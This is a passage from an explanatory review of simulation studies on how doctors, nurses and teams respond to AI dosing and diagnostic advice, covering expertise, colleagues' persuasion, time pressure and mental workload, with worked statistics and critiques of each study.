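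The break-even rate in the first row of the table is based on the number of errors, not on how much harm they do. If each error the AI causes does twice as much damage as each one it prevents, the rate falls from 20% to about 11%.

### Better doctors or easier errors?

Intensive care doctors may have done well in the mock ward because they know enough to resist bad advice, or because the doses were so extreme that almost anyone with some training would have stopped them. A hospital needs to know which explanation is right. If expertise made the difference, it could restrict the system to experienced staff, but if the errors were just easy to spot, experienced staff would miss subtle ones too.

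Studies of medical images give some evidence that expertise helps clinicians notice an AI's mistakes. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists of differing experience did about equally well when the supposed AI was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% of the images correctly, and even the most experienced rated only 45.5% correctly.

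*Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma* also used a mock AI. Trainees were right 66.5% of the time when it gave the correct answer and 41.5% when it gave a wrong one. For experts, the difference was not statistically significant.

But clinicians who reject more AI advice aren't necessarily better at recognising its errors. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* looked at what clinicians did when an AI disagreed with their first diagnosis. Professors rejected the AI's answer 34% of the time and senior residents 16%. When they rejected it, the professors' final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases and the senior residents' in 14 of 30, so the professors were not clearly better at choosing when to overrule the AI. Junior residents did worse and were right in 8 of 48 cases, according to the published totals.

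There is also evidence that some errors are easier to spot. In the mock ward, juniors and seniors stopped similar shares of the gross errors, as one would expect if spotting them took little expertise. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found that participants' trust was a less accurate indicator of whether the advice was right when they considered the case difficult. They also found that trust was a more accurate indicator among participants with more than ten years' experience, so both explanations may be partly true.

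The mock ward's doctors and the nursing students differed in expertise and also saw different errors, so comparing them can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of how obvious an error is. A better experiment would show the same patients to experienced intensive care doctors and to novices, with gross errors in some of the AI's advice, subtle errors in some and none in the rest. If only expertise matters, the experienced doctors should do better by about the same margin on both kinds of error. If only obviousness matters, both groups should catch most gross errors and miss many subtle ones. If the experienced doctors do better only on subtle errors, that would mean expertise matters most when the mistake is hard to see. The error-free advice would show whether the experienced doctors are just rejecting more advice, good or bad.

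Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose seniors stop 83% of gross errors and 60% of subtle ones, while juniors stop 79% and 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap between seniors and juniors is wider for subtle errors, the experiment would need about 240 trials for each combination of experience and error size. If each doctor saw two errors of each size, it would need about 240 doctors, six times as many as in the mock ward. This estimate doesn't account for correlation between answers from the same doctor.

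Investigators would also need errors that are subtle but unambiguous. They could plant the mistake in the patient's data instead of the recommended dose. Noradrenaline doses depend on body weight, so if the system and the pump both had 140 kg recorded for a patient who weighs 70 kg, a recommended dose of 0.10 mcg/kg/min would lead the pump to deliver 14 micrograms a minute instead of 7. The recommended dose would look ordinary, but a doctor who compared the recorded weight with the patient in the bed could spot the error.

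## How do colleagues change the response to AI advice?

Colleagues can change what a doctor does with AI advice, but it is unclear how often this happens in intensive care or whether it makes patients safer. In the mock ward, a nurse persuaded two of 38 doctors to accept an unsafe dose they had first decided to stop. A Swiss study of 45 intensive care teams suggests that information from a machine may help people voice doubts, though the study's design does not rule out other explanations.

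Most experiments test one clinician alone at a screen. On a ward, a nurse usually sets the pump and a consultant may review the plan an hour later. Either could catch a dosing error that the doctor missed, or talk the doctor out of a sound objection to the AI's advice. Colleagues can also shape a doctor's attitude to AI before a patient arrives. In the interview study *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor described a "herd effect", in which seeing others avoid the tool would make the doctor less likely to use it. Some clinicians in a trauma study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), worried that ignoring an AI's advice could make their team distrust them.

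### Three attempts to change a doctor's mind

Festor and colleagues tested this influence in their mock ward. The AI recommended an unsafe dose in two of each doctor's cases. In one of these, the researcher playing the nurse waited until the doctor had said whether they would stop the dose, then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. The nurse's arguments covered the technology's benefits, its limitations and the legal position. Thirty-six doctors kept to their decision, and two junior doctors switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

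The nurse challenged the decision to stop the recommendation after the doctors had written their final prescriptions. The article's abstract inaccurately describes this as persuading doctors to change their dose 5% of the time.

Festor and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 103% for the share of doctors who held firm. No share can exceed 100%. The usual formula breaks down when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and Wilson's formula works better:

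$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 2/38$, $n = 38$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval for the share of doctors who changed their minds is 1.5% to 17.3%. That range is wide enough to support very different conclusions about safety. Suppose doctors see 1,000 unsafe doses and a nurse argues with them every time. At the mock ward's stop rate, about 170 doses would get through without the nurse. Her arguments would add 15 more at the low end of the interval, which hardly matters, and 173 at the high end, which would roughly double the total. Estimating the rate to within three percentage points would take about 200 doctors.

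The result is even weaker evidence about seniority. About 17 of the 38 doctors were juniors, so if seniority made no difference, there would still be a 19% chance that both of the persuaded doctors were juniors.

It is also unclear how much the nurse's arguments mattered, because no doctor heard the stop question again without them. A few might have changed their answer just from being asked twice. The doctors had just stated their decision aloud, which may have made them reluctant to reverse it. A nurse who says "the computer wants more noradrenaline" before the doctor has decided could have more influence. The same researcher played the nurse every time, so the result might depend on her manner. None of the doctors had the working relationship with her that they have with nurses on their own unit.

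Nurses can also argue against bad advice. If doctors stopped unsafe doses as often in these 38 cases as in the others, they had initially accepted the dose in about six. The scripts appear to have included challenges to either decision, yet no doctor switched from accepting to stopping. With only about six chances to switch, that result is compatible with nurses persuading doctors to stop the dose in nearly 40% of such cases, so the experiment can't show whether nurses would do more good than harm.

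Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the nurse's talking points could have prevented the two reversals. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that their sample is too small to estimate how often colleagues sway each other.

### Who knows what, and who says so

A team's knowledge helps the patient only if it reaches the person making the decision. Psychologists use the term transactive memory for a team's shared sense of who knows what. A doctor with a good sense of this asks the night nurse when the blood pressure started to fall and checks the ventilator to see how stiff the lungs have become. But team members tend to repeat facts everybody already has, and may never mention a fact that only one of them knows.

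People may also keep quiet because they fear being wrong or starting a conflict, particularly with someone senior. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Human-AI teaming* that a machine could make speaking up easier. A nurse who points to a reading on a screen risks less embarrassment than one who contradicts a consultant on personal judgement alone.

To test this idea, the investigators observed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses from a large Swiss teaching hospital during their yearly simulation training. The participants had nearly 12 years' experience on average. The investigators randomly divided them into 45 teams of four. Some knew each other, but none had worked in the same team before.

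Each team treated a mannequin simulating one of three emergencies: a heart attack that disrupted the heart's electrical signals, multiple injuries with air trapped around a lung, or septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that continuously measures the patient's breathing, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and adjusts its own settings. The article calls it Autovent to conceal the brand. Every team member had used the ventilator at work for at least six months.

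Two intensive care specialists watched the recordings and scored each team on a checklist of 29 to 34 items covering the speed and accuracy of diagnosis and the quality of treatment. The investigators then split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

### Turning a conversation into data

An observer who did not know the hypotheses divided the recordings into 9,850 acts and gave each one a code. An act could be a glance at a screen or a single point in a conversation. Coding acts gives more detail than coding whole turns of speech because, as *Modeling Temporal Interaction Dynamics in Organizational Settings* explains, a person may propose an idea and give a reason for it in the same turn. A second observer coded a tenth of the data. The two observers' agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across the codes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is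 perfect.

| Code | What counted | Lower-performing teams, per 20 minutes | Higher-performing teams, per 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a colleague | Seeking information from the person who has it | 17.9 | 22.3 |
| Consulting the AI | Opening the ventilator's screens and studying its data | 19.1 | 16.5 |
| New hypothesis | Suggesting a diagnosis or summarising the evidence | 11.6 | 14.0 |
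| Using other technology | Looking at a monitor or using an ultrasound machine, for example | 17.2 | 14.8 |
| Speaking up | Voicing doubt or contradicting a colleague | 4.7 | 5.7 |

In Bienefeld and colleagues' example of speaking up, a team member rejects a colleague's suspicion that fluid is squeezing the heart, because the ventilator shows very small breaths and the right lung sounds wrong.

None of the five rates differed significantly between the two groups. The better teams consulted the ventilator slightly less often, so the study gives no reason to think that using the AI more leads to better care. Bienefeld and colleagues were more interested in what people did right after consulting it.

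They used lag sequential analysis, which tests whether one act follows another more often than chance would produce. For every pair of consecutive acts, the analyst notes what came first and what came next. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of pairs in which act $G$ comes first and act $T$ follows would be:

$$m_{GT} = \frac{(\text{pairs that start with } G) \times (\text{pairs that end with } T)}{\text{all pairs}}$$

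The analyst compares this with the observed number, $x_{GT}$. *Cognitive Differences and the Coding Analysis of the Interaction Behavior Patterns*, a study of innovation teams, applies the same test to higher- and lower-performing teams:

$$z_{GT} = \frac{x_{GT} - m_{GT}}{\sqrt{m_{GT}\,(1-p_G)(1-p_T)}}$$

Here $p_G$ is the share of pairs that start with $G$, and $p_T$ is the share that end with $T$. A value above 1.96 means $T$ follows $G$ significantly more often than expected, and a value below −1.96 means significantly less often.

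Suppose a recording contains 1,000 pairs, of which 250 start with someone consulting the ventilator and 80 end with someone speaking up. Chance would produce $250 \times 80 / 1{,}000 = 20$ pairs with both. If there are 30, then:

$$z = \frac{30 - 20}{\sqrt{20 \times 0.75 \times 0.92}} \approx 2.7$$

With four times as much data and the same proportions, $z$ would double to 5.4, so a large $z$ doesn't necessarily mean a strong link.

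### What followed a look at the ventilator

| Sequence | Higher-performing teams ($z$) | Lower-performing teams ($z$) |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the AI, then a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the AI, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague, then a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, new hypotheses and doubts both followed a look at the ventilator more often than expected by chance, but neither did so significantly in the weaker teams. After someone asked a colleague a question, both groups raised new hypotheses less often than expected. They also raised doubts less often, though for the weaker teams this last result fell just short of significance.

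The article lists a p-value of 0.012 for the 1.55 in the top row, which would make that result significant, but the correct value is 0.12. Several other p-values are also slightly off, but these errors don't change which results are significant.

The strongest result, a $z$ of 5.09, reflects a modest number of events. If the better teams produced about half of the 9,850 acts, in the proportions in the table of codes, speaking up would immediately follow a look at the ventilator about 85 times by chance. A $z$ of 5.09 corresponds to about 125 times, or roughly two extra doubts voiced per team. Two doubts could still save a patient if one of them corrects the diagnosis.

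Bienefeld and colleagues predicted a difference between better and weaker teams, but a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. Dividing the gap between the two groups' $z$ values by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a rough test of the difference, which is significant for speaking up (p ≈ 0.003) but could easily be due to chance for new hypotheses (p ≈ 0.30).

Even the result for speaking up is less certain than it looks, because the test treats every act as independent. Acts by the same team resemble each other, and *Modeling Temporal Interaction Dynamics in Organizational Settings* recommends accounting for this. Each team consulted the ventilator about 50 times. A correlation of only about 0.03 between a team's consultations would be enough, by the design effect, to make the difference between the groups non-significant.

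### Other explanations for the pattern

Every team in the Swiss study used the self-adjusting ventilator, so the study can't show that AI made anyone speak up. Good teams may simply look at the right screen and say what they notice, whether or not the machine uses AI. The investigators could have tested this, because they coded looks at ordinary monitors separately, but they reported only what followed consulting the ventilator and asking a colleague. If doubts were just as common after a look at an ordinary monitor, the finding would be about reading instruments in general rather than about AI.

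The difference between asking a colleague and looking at the ventilator may come from how conversations work. People who ask a question usually wait for the answer, or ask another question, before proposing a diagnosis. People look at a ventilator silently, so anyone can speak next. The analysis covered only the next act, so a doubt prompted by a colleague's answer half a minute later would not count. The analysis also did not require the doubt to come from the person who had looked at the ventilator.

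The definition of speaking up also partly built the order of events into the data, because observers used the code for contradictions that came after someone had got information from the ventilator or a colleague.

The median split can put two teams with almost the same score in different groups, and a mediocre team and an excellent one in the same group. The three emergencies may also have differed in difficulty, and the article doesn't report how many of the better teams had each one. A ventilator's readings reveal more about air trapped around a lung than about a heart attack. If teams with the lung injury happened to score higher, the better teams would appear to make more use of the ventilator simply because it was more useful for their patient. The specialists also gave higher scores for a quick, correct diagnosis, which they could hear only if somebody said it aloud, so teams that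 talked more about possible diagnoses had an advantage.

Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, and that a ventilator may have limited how teams could interact with the AI. The second limitation is more serious for the safety of AI advice. The ventilator adjusted itself and displayed data, but the investigators planted no bad recommendations for the team to accept or refuse. The study therefore shows how people talk about information from a machine, but not whether they would challenge the machine when it is wrong.

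If staff get used to speaking up only when a machine supports them, they may stop voicing doubts that rest on their own judgement. For example, a nurse who is worried because a patient "looks wrong" might say nothing if no machine output supports the concern.

### Teams with and without a diagnostic display

A smaller German study, unlike the Swiss one, had a comparison group. *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 14 anaesthetist–nurse pairs to work with or without a diagnostic display. The pairs worked in a mock operating theatre, where the patient developed malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs.

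A pair with the display entered a suspected diagnosis. The screen then showed that diagnosis and six alternatives, each with a row of symptoms, and green boxes marked the symptoms that were present. The display was a prototype that a researcher in another room updated by hand.

Nurses contributed more when the team had the display. Without it, the anaesthetist usually led the diagnosis, and some nurses gave an opinion only when asked. In one team with the display, the anaesthetist was busy preparing drugs, so the nurse entered the diagnosis and read out the symptoms to check. In another, the anaesthetist wondered whether the patient had sepsis rather than malignant hyperthermia. The nurse pointed to the green boxes for malignant hyperthermia, counted them aloud and compared them with those for the other diagnoses, and the anaesthetist agreed to start treatment.

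Nurses with the display also rated their workload 28% lower (p = 0.029). But the display didn't clearly speed up the diagnosis, which took 545 seconds on average with it and 519 without. With only seven teams in each group, the results are compatible with the display shortening the diagnosis by about four minutes or lengthening it by five. The observations about teamwork may also be biased, because anyone watching the recordings could see which teams had the display.

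The display pointed to the correct diagnosis in this scenario, so the nurse's argument was a good one. If the display had been wrong, its green boxes would have strengthened a bad argument, and the nurse would have done sincerely what the mock ward's nurse did from a script.

### Does a second opinion provide a second check?

Teams with the display tended to call the senior physician later, usually to report their diagnosis and ask for extra staff. That could remove a useful safeguard. Doctors in the mock ward stopped or escalated 92% of unsafe advice, but escalating it prevents harm only if a senior colleague catches the error.

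The calls in the teams without the display cast some doubt on that assumption. In five of the six teams that Wolf and colleagues describe, the call didn't influence the diagnosis. The anaesthetist had already decided and used the call to present the supporting evidence. In one call, the senior physician barely got to speak. The diagnosis was right, so there may have been nothing to correct, but a senior physician who hears a one-sided summary over the phone would have difficulty noticing a mistake.

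How much a second person helps depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them misses 17% of unsafe doses, as the mock ward's doctors did, and either can stop a dose. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss $0.17^2$, or about 2.9%. If their mistakes have a correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is:

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $\rho = 0.4$, this comes to 8.5%, so 85 of every 1,000 unsafe doses would get past both people instead of 29. A correlation is likely when both look at the same AI screen, or when the second person hears the first person's conclusion before examining the patient. A hospital could reduce it by having the senior doctor choose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation or the junior's, although this takes time.

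### What simulation educators propose

In an October 2026 position paper without new data, Shaikh and Eppich argue that simulation training should treat AI as a member of the team. They cite research in which people in teams with an AI reverted to brief, task-focused exchanges and stopped elaborating on what they knew. The German anaesthetic teams, however, talked more when they had the display. The tasks differed, and a shared screen that prompts two people to check symptoms together may have a different effect from an AI that only gives answers.

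The article proposes training sessions in which instructors first explain the AI's role and known limits. During the scenario, they would deliberately expose the team to AI errors and give its members practice in overriding them. Clinicians would also learn to ask the AI for information that nobody else has. Afterwards, the team would discuss how it reacted to incorrect advice and whether it used or ignored the AI's contributions.

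These ideas are sensible, but there is little evidence that they would work. Neither the training in the Pakistani trial nor the feedback in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment clearly protected clinicians from wrong advice. Practising as a team might work better than either, because colleagues can correct each other, but researchers would need to test this.

Shaikh and Eppich point out that established scales for rating clinical teamwork don't measure how well a team decides when to overrule an AI. They also call for studies that follow trainees into real clinical work, since good behaviour in a simulation may not last.

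An experiment on colleagues' influence could give teams both safe and unsafe recommendations and have an actor support the advice, oppose it or stay silent. Including safe advice would show whether an objecting colleague helps the doctor tell safe advice from unsafe or just makes the doctor more likely to refuse. As with a test of explanations, investigators would need about 164 unsafe trials in each condition to detect a ten-point rise in the stop rate. If each team did one unsafe trial in each condition, the experiment would need 164 teams, or 656 people with four clinicians per team. That is more than three times as many people as took part in the Swiss study.

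## What happens when the decision is urgent?

Nobody knows yet whether urgency makes intensive care doctors worse at catching unsafe AI advice. In Festor and colleagues' mock ward, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but they were under no time pressure, with about seven minutes planned for each patient. The evidence on urgency comes mostly from other settings. Pathologists working against a ten-second countdown seemed to rely slightly more on an AI, but the AI didn't mislead them more often. Trauma clinicians often decided before an AI's recommendation appeared.

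### Less checking or less attention

Urgency could make doctors follow more of the AI's advice or less of it. A doctor in a hurry might set the pump to the recommended dose without checking the chart. If urgency reduces checking in this way, doctors will follow more advice, both good and bad, and more unsafe doses will reach patients. But a doctor might also be too busy to look at the AI screen, in which case the AI would neither cause new mistakes nor correct the doctor's own.

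The danger of ignoring the AI depends on what happens by default. If the system only gives advice, a doctor who ignores it gives the dose they would have chosen anyway. If the system adjusts the pump unless somebody stops it, as in the scenario for the mock ward's stop question, a doctor who ignores it lets every unsafe dose through.

Some experiments outside medicine suggest that people in a hurry stick with whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes two of them. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people saw an AI's prediction at the start and then predicted students' performance. With more time, they were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong AI prediction. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's advice only after people had given their own answer. With more time, people were more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

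The findings aren't fully consistent. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), time pressure marginally increased over-reliance on the AI when people saw its advice after giving a first answer. In the same experiments, people under time pressure answered faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the advice first. Showing advice first is therefore attractive for emergencies, but hurried people may find the AI's errors hardest to correct in that format.

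None of these participants were experts. If doctors behave similarly, time pressure might help them resist bad advice when they choose a dose before seeing the AI's, as in the mock ward, but make bad advice harder to resist when the AI's dose is already on the screen.

### Ten seconds per image

The best controlled test of time pressure with medical experts comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images with AI help at least two weeks later. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

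The AI was a working model. Its predictions were very accurate for about half of the images and often far off for the rest. On average it still helped, because participants' estimates were closer to the correct percentage with the AI than without it:

| | Average error without AI | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

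To measure automation bias, the investigators used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for reliable direct DNA sequencing. They counted the cases in which a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off but moved to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

The 7% can't be compared with the 17% of unsafe doses that doctors let through in the mock ward, because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If, for example, participants were right on their own and the AI was wrong in a fifth of the assessments, they gave in to the AI in about a third of those cases.

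Time pressure may still affect how often people are misled, even though the counts were identical. With 280 assessments in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points. The true rate under pressure could be as high as 11%, which would be a large increase.

When the AI did mislead participants, their errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 cases, the errors varied widely, and the investigators didn't test the difference statistically. If the cases are independent, the reported standard deviations give a 95% interval that runs from errors about 4 points smaller under pressure to errors 21 points larger. It is plausible that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but these data are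 weak evidence for it.

The increase in reliance on the AI was statistically significant. Rosbach and colleagues measured it with a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports nearly the same figures (0.49 and 0.55), but they appear to come from the same experiment, so they aren't independent confirmation.

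Part of the increase may come from the measure itself, which uses an estimate the participant made weeks earlier as the "first" answer. Suppose a pathologist sees the AI's prediction of 20% and settles on 30%. If the pathologist's earlier estimate was 40%, reliance is 0.50. If hurry had pushed that earlier estimate to 50%, reliance would be 0.67, even though the advice and the final answer were the same. Hurry made the unaided estimates worse by 1.7 points on average. A regression in the same paper, in which the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, has a similar weakness, because an erratic first estimate predicts the final one less well.

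More experienced participants relied on the AI less. In the investigators' model, reliance was about 0.18 lower for participants with over 15 years' experience than for those with under five, a difference three times the apparent effect of the countdown. This could matter on wards where junior doctors handle emergencies at night, but only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience.

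### Why a countdown is not an emergency

A patient in septic shock can get worse while the doctor is deciding, whereas a tissue image doesn't change. Rosbach and colleagues point out that even in pathology, time pressure normally comes from the number of samples waiting rather than a time limit on each one. The task in their study also had no immediate life-or-death consequences, and participants saw no clinical information about the patient. An intensive care doctor may be setting a noradrenaline dose while a nurse asks about another patient and a relative waits outside.

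The countdown also applied only mild pressure. The increase in unaided errors was barely significant even in a one-sided test. If real emergencies disrupt doctors' thinking more than the countdown did, the effect on reliance could be larger, or it could be reversed. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance services, describes how stress can make people reject correct solutions, delay decisions or fall back on rules of thumb. A doctor who falls back on a familiar dose might resist a bad recommendation better than a calm colleague who considers it carefully.

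### Advice that comes after the decision

The trauma experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* is closer to a medical emergency. The 35 participants worked in surgery, emergency medicine or critical care in six American hospital systems. They decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery, in 12 cases based on real patients. A voice recording of about a minute and a half gave the ambulance report and then the examination findings. Participants had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended, and a clock showed the time remaining.

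In some cases they had no AI. In others, a display summarised the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In a third group of cases, the same display also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment once the recording ended. The investigators wrote the recommendations themselves and made three of every 12 wrong.

| Display | Correct, if the final answer came during the recording | Correct, if it came afterwards | Odds ratio against no AI (95% interval) |
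|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% | |
| Summary | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Summary and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Participants made significantly better decisions with both the summary and the recommendation than without AI (p = 0.01). The summary alone didn't clearly help. But the difference between the two AI displays could be due to chance (p = 0.15), so the experiment doesn't show that adding a recommendation to the summary improves decisions.

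It is also doubtful that the recommendations caused the improvement. They appeared only when the recording ended, so until then both AI displays looked the same. Yet answers that participants settled during the recording were already right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases, compared with 55% in the summary cases. The 64% is slightly inflated because it excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer, but there were only 16 such corrections. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between decisions with right and wrong recommendations (p = 0.47). If participants had improved by following the advice, the right recommendations should have helped more than the wrong ones.

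Participants may have taken more care when they expected the AI to give its own answer, or the difference during the recording may have been chance. The few who changed their minds after seeing a recommendation mostly did so for the better. When the recommendation was right, participants corrected 15 of their 66 wrong answers. When it was wrong, they changed 2 of their 31 right answers to wrong ones. These numbers are encouraging but too small to establish that hurried clinicians can tell good advice from bad.

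In 134 of 408 decisions, participants answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. The time limit hadn't forced them to move on, since participants ran out of time in only eight of the experiment's 816 decisions. About half of all first answers came before the voice had reported any examination findings. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether. Several thought the advice lacked nuance, and others distrusted a system when they didn't know how its developers had trained it.

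This fits the idea that urgency reduces attention to AI, but the experiment can't confirm it because every participant worked under time pressure in every case. Clinicians might have ignored just as many recommendations if they'd had more time.

The experiment exposes a timing problem that any emergency system would face. Early advice can still influence the decision, but the AI has little information to base it on, while later advice may be more accurate but reach the doctor after they have acted. A sepsis dosing system that summarises the patient in four-hour steps may also respond too slowly when blood pressure collapses within ten minutes, recommending a dose that suited the patient's earlier condition.

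### A chatbot for diabetic ketoacidosis

A chatbot adds to the time pressure because somebody has to type in the question and read the answer. Monzani, Barra and colleagues studied this in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (2026), using a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Doctors have to replace fluid, give insulin and keep potassium within safe limits, adjusting all three as new blood results come in.

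Twelve Italian specialists in childhood diabetes, with about ten years' experience on average, each led a team through the same case. They could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4, to which the investigators had added current treatment guidelines and the ability to do calculations. Afterwards they rated it on a scale from −3 to +3, on which anything below −0.8 counts as negative:

| Quality | Average rating (95% interval) |
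|---|---|
| Novelty | +1.4 (0.8 to 2.0) |
| Attractiveness | −0.9 (−1.3 to −0.5) |
| Clarity | −1.05 (−1.5 to −0.6) |
| Dependability | −1.1 (−1.5 to −0.7) |
| Efficiency | −1.2 (−1.6 to −0.8) |

The chatbot could reproduce the guidelines correctly, but its answers were long and barely tailored to the patient. The specialists had to pick out the useful parts and check them when they were busiest. To get a good answer, the team also had to collect and enter precise, timed measurements. Monzani and colleagues argue that a team able to do all this has little need for the chatbot.

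They add that a chatbot can't tell whether a surprising blood result is real. Their example is a low potassium reading caused by damaged blood cells, but damaged cells release potassium, which normally makes the reading too high. Their point still holds, because someone who knows how a nurse took the sample may have reason to doubt a number the chatbot accepts.

These ratings credibly record what the specialists thought of the tool, but they don't show whether it affected the patient's treatment. Monzani and colleagues also set out to assess performance, but their short article reports no treatment times, doses or errors, and no comparison with teams that worked without the chatbot. Their conclusion that the chatbot increased mental load is therefore based on what the specialists said and what observers saw. According to the article's subtitle, AI isn't ready to lead the treatment of ketoacidosis,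 but a specialist was in charge in every session, so the simulation didn't test whether AI could lead.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations behind current models. A newer model might give answers that fit the patient better and are less wordy, which was one of the specialists' complaints. But someone would still have to enter the data unless the model was connected directly to the monitors and laboratory, so the extra work they also complained about may remain.

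### Medical students who stopped talking

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026), a small Finnish trial, randomly assigned eight teams of final-year medical students, 41 people in all, to work with or without ChatGPT-4o mini. Each team went through 18 trauma scenarios with videos, mannequins and questions. The students had no training in using the chatbot and chose to write to it in Finnish.

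The chatbot made the teams neither faster (p = 0.88) nor more accurate. From the published results, teams with it gave the right answer 83% of the time and teams without it 93%, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Most of the scenarios were too easy to reveal any effect, because every team got them right. That includes the most urgent ones, as the first three rows show:

| Scenario | Typical time without chatbot | Typical time with chatbot | Teams correct without | Teams correct with |
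|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or threatened airway | 13 seconds | 17 seconds | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Air trapped under pressure around a lung | 12.5 seconds | 15.5 seconds | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Massive bleeding from a broken pelvis | 36.5 seconds | 57 seconds | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| When to open the chest after inserting a drain | 36 seconds | 25 seconds | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

None of the differences in time was significant. In the last scenario, the four teams with the chatbot answered sooner, but all were wrong. All four also failed two questions about repairing a broken shin bone, which some of the other teams got right. Gustafsson and colleagues noticed factual errors in the chatbot's Finnish answers but kept no record of the conversations, so it is impossible to tell whether those errors caused the wrong decisions.

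The students with the chatbot also talked less. They often turned to the laptop or silently read the chatbot's answer instead of discussing the case, and frequently left the decision to the chatbot. Reading didn't slow them down overall, because it replaced discussion. A facilitator rated teamwork at 5 out of 5 for all four teams without the chatbot, and at 3, 3, 4 and 5 for the four teams with it. With so few teams, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The ratings could also have been influenced by the facilitator seeing which teams had the laptop.

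If the pattern is real, it is a different kind of harm from the one the diabetes specialists complained about. They found checking the chatbot's answers a burden, while the students seem to have skipped much of it. Expertise could explain the difference, since a specialist knows enough to distrust a vague answer, but the two simulations differed in too many other ways to be sure.

### What AI does to mental load

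AI seems to either free up or take up a doctor's attention, depending on what it does. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 health workers. Most measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

The review's most favourable results concern software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. In two studies that Gong and colleagues could combine, clinicians reported clearly less effort and time pressure when using it. These results came mostly from outpatient clinics and from volunteers who were keen to try the software. This is a guess, but a doctor who spends less effort on notes might have more left for checking a dose.

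Only three of the 21 studies looked at decision support, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as very low. In a children's emergency department, workload scores rose from 43 to 57 after a sepsis alert was introduced. In a simulation with 44 doctors and nurses, workload scores were 57.1 with a tool for managing massive transfusions and 64.5 with paper instructions. In another simulation, 32 doctors using a guide to children's care reported about half the mental demand.

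The two tools that lowered workload helped clinicians with a task they already had to do. The alert interrupted them with a new task, because somebody had to decide whether the child really had sepsis. *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork* reports a similar benefit in 18 simulated cardiac arrests in children. Team leaders guided by augmented reality rated mental demand 28 points lower, and frustration 38 points lower, than leaders with a standard pocket card. That system may not use AI, which suggests that the kind of help matters more than the technology. However, the alert was also the only one of these tools in real use, so the setting could explain the difference.

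A sepsis dosing system could raise or lower a doctor's workload. Displaying an agreed resuscitation sequence on a screen saves the doctor from having to remember it, and colleagues who know the sequence can easily spot a wrong step. Fluid and noradrenaline doses have no agreed sequence to check a recommendation against, so each new dose gives the doctor something more to judge. A doctor who accepts doses without judging them would also report a lower workload, so low workload scores are reassuring only if the doctor still catches the unsafe doses. None of the three decision-support studies in the review deliberately included unsafe doses to test this.

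## Do simulation findings hold on real wards, and what do regulators ask for?

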